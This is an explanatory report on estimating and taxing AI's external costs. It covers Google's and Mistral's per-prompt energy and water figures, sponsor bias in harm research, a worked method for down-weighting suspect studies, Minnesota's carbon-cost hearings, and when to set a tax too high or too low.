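Anyone can inspect Dominion's published accounts, but only Google can measure what a Gemini prompt uses. In August 2025, Google reported that the median prompt used 0.24 watt-hours of energy and 0.26 millilitres of water, and emitted 0.03 grams of carbon dioxide.

Google chose to include idle backup servers, ordinary processors, memory and cooling in its electricity figure, as well as the AI chips. Counting only the active AI chips would have given 0.10 watt-hours, less than half the published figure. Google's figure excludes training, the internet connection and the user's device. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had earlier given 0.34 watt-hours for an average ChatGPT query in a blog post that included no method others could check.

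Google chose a more favourable boundary for carbon by crediting itself for the clean power it buys. Its figures imply about 125 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, less than a third of the roughly 400 grams from a gas plant. If a gas plant supplies the extra electricity, the prompt emits about 0.1 grams, and a carbon charge based on Google's figure would be less than a third of what it should be.

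Google's water figure covers only what its data centres themselves consume. Shaolei Ren, an engineer at the University of California, Riverside, who studies AI's water use, objected that this leaves out the water that power plants evaporate to generate the electricity. In July 2025 the French company Mistral AI, which counted more of the supply chain, published a figure of 45 millilitres for a page-long answer, about 170 times Google's. The length of the answer explains some of the difference, but the companies' interests can't, because both have an interest in a low number.

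Google has not published the average energy use per prompt or the number of prompts, so outsiders can't calculate the total energy its prompts use. An electricity tax doesn't require either figure, because utilities meter the data centers. A pollution charge on tokens would require a figure for energy per token and some way to check it.

### Economists inside AI companies

AI companies also hold the best data on what people do with AI. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), by economists at OpenAI and Harvard, used software to classify more than a million conversations and found that by mid-2025 more than 70% of messages were unrelated to work. An authority that wanted to spread the cost of layoffs over all tokens would need a figure like this, but researchers elsewhere can't recalculate it because they don't have the conversations.

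AI companies sometimes publish data that could hurt their own interests. Anthropic publishes an Economic Index based on how customers use its Claude models. In September 2025 it reported that 77% of business use through its programming interface followed a pattern of automation, in which the customer hands over a whole task. This finding is awkward for Anthropic because it might one day have to pay a tax on replacing workers. The figure doesn't measure lost jobs, though, since a business may automate work that nobody did before.

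It is hard to say whether an AI company would want estimates of AI's harms to be high or low. Investors will pay more for a technology that can replace a lot of labour, but lawmakers are more likely to tax it. A company may gain from a high estimate of how much work AI can do and a low estimate of the harm to the workers it replaces.

The clearest complaint so far is about selective publication. In December 2025 *WIRED* reported that at least two members of OpenAI's economic research team had left, and that people familiar with the matter said the company had become reluctant to publish work on AI's economic harms. One economist's parting message described a tension between rigorous analysis and acting as an advocacy arm. OpenAI's chief strategy officer told staff that the company should build solutions as well as publish research on hard subjects. This account relies heavily on unnamed sources.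 If it is right, the published studies could all be accurate and still understate the harm, just as a few favourable drug trials can mislead when the rest go unpublished.

Companies also fund outside economists, as Anthropic does with research grants through its Economic Futures Program. Korinek's unpaid seat on the company's advisory council is a weaker tie, and he and Lockwood disclose it. Their advice to hold off on compute taxes suits Anthropic, but it follows from a theorem Diamond and Mirrlees proved in 1971, and readers can check each step. Outsiders cannot check a classification of private conversations this way, so a financial tie matters more in that kind of research.

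### Funders who may prefer a high estimate

Opponents of data centres pay for research too. A conservation group commissioned a study that estimated annual damage of $53 million to $99 million from gas turbines at a Virginia data centre. The sponsor's interest doesn't make the figure wrong, and Qiang and colleagues estimated $49 million for a much-studied site in Mississippi, so damage on this scale is plausible. The assumption to check is how much the turbines run. Virginia's backup generators emitted only 7% of what their permits allowed in 2023, so an estimate for them based on permitted emissions would have been about 14 times too high.

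The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, found 130 projects to connect data centres to the grid in seven PJM states in 2024, at a cost of $4.36 billion. It announced that a "loophole" had cost customers over $4 billion. Planning documents described only six of the projects as free to other customers. But as Beer and colleagues note, the group acknowledged that its total doesn't subtract what data centres may have paid under special contracts, so the $4.36 billion is closer to an upper limit than to a measured loss. Like the trade group's announcement, this one presented a limited finding as a broad one, but in the opposite direction.

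Estimates of catastrophic risk depend on a small group of funders, many of whom already believe the risk is high. AI Impacts, which ran the survey that Jones cites, has received grants from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a foundation that has made AI risk one of its priorities. The more than 2,500 researchers surveyed gave their own answers, but the survey's designers chose the questions, and a change of wording moved the median estimate from 5% to 10%, which would double the charge on a training run.

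Some funders also own shares in AI companies. Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who funds AI safety research, led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021, and Dustin Moskovitz, the main donor behind Open Philanthropy, took part. A high harm estimate could help such a company if it led to safety rules that smaller rivals couldn't afford to meet, but it could also lead to a tax of billions of dollars on the company's next model. The funders' shares therefore give them no clear reason to want a high estimate, and any bias is more likely to come from their beliefs.

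### Industry ties across AI research

*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity, and Larger Recency Bias* (2025) examined about 50,000 papers from ten leading AI conferences. The share with industry funding rose from less than 2% in 2015 to more than 11% in 2020. Among papers from 2018 to 2022, 12% of the industry-funded ones were highly cited, compared with 4% of those with other funding. The industry-funded papers also increasingly cited one another. These citation patterns matter if officials look for the most cited estimate, but they don't show whether funding changed any results.

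The closest comparison is social media research. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) found that about half of the papers in top journals had authors with disclosable ties to industry, most of which were not disclosed. Papers with these ties were less likely to study the effects of a platform's design. This resembles tobacco companies paying for research on carpet fumes. A similar gap in AI research would leave some harms with no estimate.

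No published study appears to compare sponsored and independent estimates of AI's harms the way Xie and Zhou compared estimates for drugs. There may not yet be enough estimates to compare. AI's effect on electricity bills is among the most studied, yet Beer and colleagues had only 11 quantitative studies to review, and these covered different places and years and rarely measured the same thing.

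## Setting a rate when the estimates may be biased

A tax authority that refused all industry-funded research would lose whatever those studies got right, and on some questions, such as how much electricity a chatbot prompt uses, companies hold the only good data. Statisticians can instead keep a suspect study but give it less weight.

### Giving a suspect study less weight

Suppose independent researchers estimate that data centres' electricity does 10 cents of damage per kilowatt-hour, with a standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) of 3 cents. Suppose also that an industry-funded study puts the damage at 4 cents, with a standard error of 2 cents.

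The usual way to combine two estimates is to weight each by its precision, which is 1 divided by the square of its standard error. The independent study gets a weight of 1/9, or 0.111, and the sponsored one gets 1/4, or 0.25:

(0.111 × 10 + 0.25 × 4) ÷ (0.111 + 0.25) = 5.8 cents

The sponsored study gets 69% of the weight in the result because it looks more precise. But a standard error measures only random error. If the sponsored researchers left out illness, for example, collecting more data would give them the same low answer with a smaller standard error.

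The authority can allow for this by treating the unknown bias as another source of error. Suppose it doesn't know whether the sponsored study's estimate is too high or too low, but thinks it could easily be off by 5 cents. The squares of separate errors add up, so the study's squared error rises from 4 to 4 + 25 = 29, and its weight falls from 0.25 to 0.034. The combined estimate rises to 8.6 cents, with the sponsored study now getting 24% of the total weight.

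If the authority also has reason to think that such studies come out 3 cents too low on average, it raises the 4 cents to 7 before combining the two estimates, and gets 9.3 cents. The standard error of the combined estimate has grown from 1.7 to 2.6 cents because the authority is allowing for more uncertainty than the published figures imply.

Discarding the study would give 10 cents and assume that its bias could be any size, while taking it at face value would assume no bias. Both assumptions are more extreme than an allowance of 5 cents.

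An allowance for bias can also stop a company from lowering its tax by paying for more studies. Suppose the industry funds ten studies that each find 4 cents. If the authority treats their biases as unrelated, so that they seem to cancel out, the combined estimate (without the 3-cent correction) falls from 8.6 to 5.5 cents. But averaging doesn't remove a bias that all ten studies share because of one sponsor's preferences. If the authority treats the bias as shared, the ten studies lower the estimate only to 8.4 cents.

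### Where the allowances come from

*Bias modelling in evidence synthesis* (Turner, Spiegelhalter and colleagues, 2009) developed this method for medical research. The paper applied it to eight studies of anti-D, an injection that stops some pregnant women from developing antibodies that could harm a later baby. Many of the studies were badly designed, and several used a different dose from the one planned for Britain. NICE had relied mainly on the two most relevant studies.

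Turner and colleagues first described an ideal version of each study. They compared the real study with the ideal one to find flaws in how the researchers had carried it out, and the ideal study with the policy question to find differences in patients or doses. Four assessors then separately marked a range for each bias that they judged twice as likely to contain the true bias as to miss it. The middle of the range gives the correction, and half its width gives the extra error. In the electricity example, an assessor who thought the sponsored estimate was probably between 8 cents too low and 2 cents too high would add 3 cents to it, with an extra error of 5 cents.

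The adjustment changed the estimated odds of developing antibodies with the injection, relative to no injection, from 0.28 to 0.25. This is a slightly larger benefit, but the estimate became much more uncertain. Using each assessor's judgements alone gave figures between 0.25 and 0.31. But the four assessors wrote the paper themselves, and nobody knows the true figure, so their agreement shows only that the method gives similar answers when used by people who think alike.

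The method takes a manageable amount of time. Each assessor needed at least two hours per study, and one of them needed at least three more to fill in a checklist. At those rates, five assessors would need about 140 hours for the 11 quantitative studies that Beer and colleagues found on data centres and electricity bills.

Past comparisons of sponsored and independent research can also supply allowances. Xie and Zhou found that sponsored studies put the cost of a healthy year of life 33% lower than independent studies did. If the same were true of the electricity study, its 4 cents should be 6, and the combined estimate would be about 9.1 cents. However, the authority would be applying a figure from medicine to electricity. Rhodes, Turner and colleagues, in *Adjusting trial results for biases in meta-analysis*, set out to combine past data on the general size of a bias with expert judgement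 about the particular study.

The danger is that an official can choose allowances to get the answer they want.

| Allowance for bias | Combined estimate |
|---|---|
| None | 5.8 cents |
| Sponsored study could be 2 cents out | 6.8 cents |
| Sponsored study could be 5 cents out | 8.6 cents |
| Sponsored study is 3 cents low, give or take 5 | 9.3 cents |
| The same, and the independent study is 2 cents high, give or take 3 | 7.6 cents |
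| Sponsored study is 10 cents low, give or take 5 | 10.9 cents |

A finance ministry that needs money would prefer the last row, and a minister who wants to attract data centres would prefer the first. Overcorrecting is also risky. If the sponsored study was right, a tax of 9.3 cents would be more than twice the harm, which is worse than no tax.

Turner and colleagues suggest several precautions. Assessors should not judge a study's bias by its result, and ideally they should not see the result. Where the decision is politically sensitive, the affected parties should approve the assessors in advance, and the tax authority should publish the checklists and ranges afterwards. The authority should also put studies funded by advocacy groups and governments through the same process.

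### How Minnesota put a price on carbon

Minnesota has tested disputed damage estimates in something close to a trial. A 1993 law requires its Public Utilities Commission, which regulates power companies, to set a range of environmental costs for each way of generating electricity. Utilities must use these values when they plan new plants. Nobody pays these amounts, but like an externality tax rate, they put a dollar value on harm.

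In 1997 the commission valued the damage from a short ton (about 0.9 tonnes) of carbon dioxide at 30 cents to $3.10. For the next 20 years it adjusted that range only for inflation. In October 2013 environmental groups asked the commission to adopt the federal social cost of carbon instead, and a year later the commission sent the dispute to an administrative law judge, LauraSue Schlatter.

Schlatter first ruled that anyone proposing a value had to show that it was reasonable and the best available. Anyone defending the old value had to meet the same standard with evidence in the new case, not by pointing to the old one. This kept the low figure from being adopted by default. The parties filed three rounds of written testimony before a hearing in September 2015. DeSmog's *Peabody's Outlier Gang Couldn't Shoot Straight* (2016) counts 19 witnesses and about 550 documents.

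Peabody Energy, the country's top coal producer according to MPR News' *Public Utilities Commission testimony looks at pollution, carbon costs* (2015), asked for a carbon cost of zero or less. The Minnesota Office of Administrative Hearings' *In the Matter of the Further Investigation into Environmental and Socioeconomic Costs* sets out Peabody's case. The physicists Richard Lindzen and William Happer and the climatologist Roy Spencer argued that the world had not warmed since 1998 and that climate models greatly overstated the warming from carbon dioxide. The economist Roger Bezdek valued the extra crops that carbon dioxide had produced between 1961 and 2012 at $3.2 trillion. He also calculated that each ton of carbon used produced about $6,700 of world output, and concluded that the benefits exceeded the costs many times over.

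Crop gains are a legitimate offset, but the $6,700 is not, because it is mostly benefits that people already pay for when they buy energy and the goods made with it.

Kevin Gurney, an expert for two state agencies, replied that 1998 was unusually hot because of El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific. The 15-year trend starting in 1998 is 0.05°C of warming per decade, but the one starting in 1996 is 0.14°C. Since 1951 the rate has been about 0.12°C. Gurney also looked up a paper that Bezdek had cited as further evidence that "global warming has ceased". It was about why trees die in dry forests, and he found no such statement in it.

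In April 2016 Schlatter rejected Peabody's claims for lack of proof, not because a coal company had paid for them. She preferred the range for future warming from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations' climate science body, because it rested on many peer-reviewed studies and several kinds of evidence.

She also criticized the federal damage estimates for drawing on fewer than 50 studies, which were neither up to date nor comprehensive. She agreed with industrial customers and utilities that damage after 2100 was harder to predict and that, at a 3% discount rate, about half of the federal value came from that period. She therefore recommended counting damage only up to 2200. The environmental groups wanted the range to include a worst case, the value that only 5% of the model's results exceed. Schlatter accepted that the federal figure probably understated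 the risk of a climate catastrophe, but found no evidence that this value measured it.

The Minnesota Public Utilities Commission settled on a range for the social cost of carbon dioxide in July 2017 by three votes to two, according to the Star Tribune's *'Social cost' of carbon dioxide emissions from power plants increased* (2017). The commission's *Order Updating Environmental Cost Values* (2018) explains the final figures. The low end counts damage up to 2100, discounted at 5% a year, and the high end counts damage up to 2300, discounted at 3%. The commission rejected the judge's end date of 2200 because no party had asked for it and using it would have meant re-running every model.

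| Who | Position | Range for 2020, per short ton |
|---|---|---|
| Value in force in 2017 | 1997 figure plus inflation | $0.44 to $4.64 |
| Peabody | No net damage | Zero or less |
| Three utilities | Federal method with many changes | About $1.30 to $4.70 |
| Commission majority | Federal method, higher discount rates | $9.05 to $42.46 |
| Judge Schlatter | Federal method, damage up to 2200 | About $11 to $57 |
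| Two dissenting commissioners | Federal values without the worst case | $12.30 to $63.56 |
| Environmental groups | All federal values | $12.30 to $126.10 |

The utilities' range comes from their *Proposed Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Recommendations* (2015), the judge's range from Skeptical Science, and the dissenters' range from Alpha News. The ranges are in dollars of slightly different years.

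Industry lost the main argument but still influenced the result. The commission dropped the 2.5% discount rate, as the utilities and industrial customers had asked, and used their 2100 cut-off for the low end. It refused the 7% rate they wanted because that rate reflects what a utility pays for capital, not how society should value future damage. The commission could judge each proposal without deciding how far to trust the interested parties who made it.

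On fine particles, however, the commission sided with a regulated company, the utility Xcel Energy. The state agencies had used AP2, a forerunner of Muller's AP4 model, to estimate damage from Minnesota sources at about $13,000 to $554,000 a ton. The judge found flaws in all three competing models, and the commission adopted Xcel's proposed values, roughly $10,000 to $25,000 a ton in cities, as the best supported by the evidence.

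A tax authority would have a harder job than the commission because a tax has to have one rate. For a gas plant that emits 0.4 tonnes per megawatt-hour, the carbon range is 0.4 to 1.9 cents per kilowatt-hour. Utilities can test a plan at both ends of the range, and the commission requires them to test it with no damage cost as well. The two ends differ mainly because of the discount rate, which the commission called a policy judgement, so more climate research won't show where in the range the tax should be.

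### How presidents changed the federal value

Xcel warned Minnesota not to rely on the federal working group that calculated the social cost of carbon, because the group might come under political influence. The White House had set up the group in 2009 with members from a dozen federal offices and departments. President Trump disbanded it in March 2017, while the Minnesota case was still open.

| Period | Federal value per tonne | Damage counted | Discount rate | Carbon damage from gas power, per kilowatt-hour |
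|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to March 2017 | About $47 | Worldwide | 3% | 1.9 cents |
| First Trump administration | About $1 to $7 | United States only | 7% and 3% | 0.04 to 0.3 cents |
| 2021, under Biden | $51 | Worldwide | 3% | 2 cents |
| 2023, under Biden | $190 | Worldwide | 2% | 7.6 cents |
| From 2025, under Trump | None in general use | – | – | – |

The 2017 drop in the US social cost of carbon came from two choices, counting only American damage and using a higher discount rate, and neither depended on new evidence about climate damage. Some people defend counting only American damage because a government answers to its own residents, but this leaves out most of the damage a tonne of carbon dioxide does. The discount rate matters even more for distant harm. Damage of $1 million in 100 years is worth $52,000 today at 3% and about $1,150 at 7%.

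The rise to $190 has a stronger scientific basis, because the Environmental Protection Agency replaced the old models with newer studies of how heat affects health, farming and energy use. But part of the increase came from a lower discount rate, which the agency justified by citing lower interest rates. With the discount rate held at 2.5%, the new models raised the estimate from about $70 to $120. The $190 figure also suited an administration that wanted stricter climate rules, as the smaller figure had suited one that wanted looser rules.

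In January 2025 Trump returned to office and again disbanded the working group, which Biden had revived. That May, the White House told agencies to stop putting a money value on greenhouse gas emissions except where the law required it. In February 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency withdrew its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, the legal basis for most federal climate rules.

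A tax law that used "the current federal value" would therefore have changed the carbon charge on gas power by a factor of 25 or more between 2020 and 2023, and then left it with no rate. Minnesota's value was more durable. Utility Dive noted that the state issued its final order as the Trump administration was abandoning the Obama-era values. The commission could do so because it had its own record of the evidence and did not depend on the working group. It has since updated the figures, and *Minnesota PUC Requires SCC Use for Utilities* refers to a 2023 version.

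### Safeguards and their record

Disclosure is the cheapest safeguard, but one of the weakest on its own. In the National Academies' *Sponsor Influences on the Quality and Independence of Health Research* (2023), Adrian Hernandez argues that someone must also assess the disclosed interest, manage it and enforce the management plan. The oil industry's 1991 report on carbon taxes named its sponsor, but people who quoted the report left the sponsor out. Disclosure is still worth requiring because it shows the authority which studies may need a bias allowance.

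**Open models and data** let critics change one assumption and see how the answer changes. Weale and Wieladek used them to show that most of the gap between central bankers' and academics' estimates depended on a few extreme results. But openness can also help a company attack good research. David Michaels describes an American law, designed by the tobacco industry, that made researchers release the raw data from federally funded studies. When the World Health Organization was about to classify diesel exhaust as a cause of cancer, consultants for engine makers used such data to re-analyse a government study of miners and turned a positive result into a negative one.

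The law placed no such duty on privately funded studies. A tax authority could refuse to consider anyone's estimate, including a re-analysis, unless others can run the model. It would need a different arrangement for private data such as chatbot conversations, perhaps an auditor who works inside the company.

**Adversarial hearings** worked best in the Minnesota case. An opposing expert had a reason to look up Bezdek's citation, so the judge learned that the cited paper was about trees. But the case took more than four years from petition to final order, and in that time the electricity an AI model uses per task could change enough to make any estimate based on it out of date. Hearings also favour whoever can afford experts. According to Skeptical Science, two of the climate scientists who answered Peabody worked unpaid. A tax authority can't count on volunteers, so it may have to fund the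 side that has no money.

**Research at arm's length** uses industry money but doesn't let industry make the decisions. Michaels's example is the Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution with money from both the Environmental Protection Agency and car makers. When industry challenged the Harvard Six Cities study, one of the studies linking soot to deaths, the institute commissioned outsiders to re-analyse the data. In 2000 they largely confirmed the original result. Both sides could accept the re-analysis because neither had chosen the analysts.

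The tobacco companies' Center for Indoor Air Research used industry money and peer review, but most of its peer-reviewed projects were about something other than second-hand smoke. A tax on AI could pay for research without letting the companies pick the questions. If AI companies paid for the $3.7 billion of annual damage that Muller attributes to AI's electricity use, 1% of the revenue would be $37 million a year.

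An advisory body's independence depends on the rules that protect it. The federal working group consisted of government departments, and a president could dissolve it with a signature. No single government can dissolve the IPCC, and Minnesota's commission and appeal court had both accepted it as a source of expertise. The IPCC is also easier to trust because it revises its estimates as the evidence changes, whichever side that helps. In 2013 it lowered the bottom of its range from 2°C to 1.5°C for the warming caused by a doubling of carbon dioxide, which helped the coal industry's case.

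Scheduled revision prevents an old figure from surviving because nobody makes the effort to challenge it, as Minnesota's did for 20 years, but it also gives lobbyists regular opportunities to influence the figure. A law could limit what they can dispute by fixing the policy choices, such as the discount rate and whose damage counts, and letting the authority update only the data every two or three years.

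### When to err high or low

In the first Minnesota case, in 1996, Judge Allan Klein recommended leaning towards low values. He argued that valuing a harm at more than twice its true size could be worse than giving it no value. This matches the straight-line market used earlier, in which a tax at twice the right rate is no better than no tax. But Klein also wrote that paying too much to avoid damage is "just as bad" as paying too little. In 2016 Schlatter pointed out that Klein had given no reason to worry more about one mistake than the other.

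When an authority is simply unsure how large the harm is, it should usually set the tax at the average of the possible harms, weighted by their likelihood. Suppose the harm in the invented market is equally likely to be $10 or $40 a unit. A $20 tax loses $125 on average, while a $25 tax loses $112.50, the smallest average loss possible with a single rate, so the authority needs a further reason to go above or below $25.

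One such reason is that some decisions are hard to reverse. Suppose a new gas plant for a data centre would be worth $100 million to its users over its lifetime, after all costs except pollution. The pollution will do either $20 million or $140 million of damage, with equal odds, and research will settle which in five years. Building now gains $20 million on average. If the decision waits for the research, the plant will be built only if the damage is low, for a gain of $80 million, or $64 million if the delay wastes a fifth of it. There is a half chance of that, so waiting gains $32 million on average. Waiting is therefore better, even though the expected damage of $80 million is less than the plant is worth.

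The developer might also choose to wait, since it would pay less tax if the damage turned out to be small. But if rivals are competing for the same grid connection, each will build now rather than lose its place. To keep them all from building until the research is done, the charge has to be $112 million, which covers the $80 million of expected damage plus the $32 million value of waiting.

Too high a tax can also do lasting damage. Suppose a laboratory's AI system is worth $60 million a year to patients and is equally likely to do $20 million or $120 million a year of harm. The expected harm is $70 million, so a tax at that level would close the laboratory. That would be a mistake if its staff would never return and a year's research would reveal the true harm. Keeping the laboratory open costs society $10 million on average in the first year, but gives a 50% chance of gaining $40 million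 a year after that. The tax should start below $60 million, provided the authority can raise it later.

So whether the authority should err toward a high or a low tax depends on which mistake would be harder to reverse. If a tax on chatbots is too high, customers can come back when it falls, but if a tax delays a drug, patients may die waiting for it. Too low a tax on carbon dioxide does lasting damage because the gas stays in the air for centuries, whereas soot stops when a plant closes. If a training run could cause an irreversible disaster, even a high tax may not be enough, and requiring testing or approval may be safer.

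Schlatter accepted that the danger of a climate tipping point justified a high value until scientists knew more, but she rejected a specific worst-case number that nobody had tied to that danger. A tax authority could apply the same standard by publishing its best estimate and separately listing any addition or deduction for irreversible harm, with reasons. Separate listing also helps prevent double counting. An official who has already raised a sponsored estimate from 4 cents to 7 to correct for bias should not add another cent because the industry can't be trusted.
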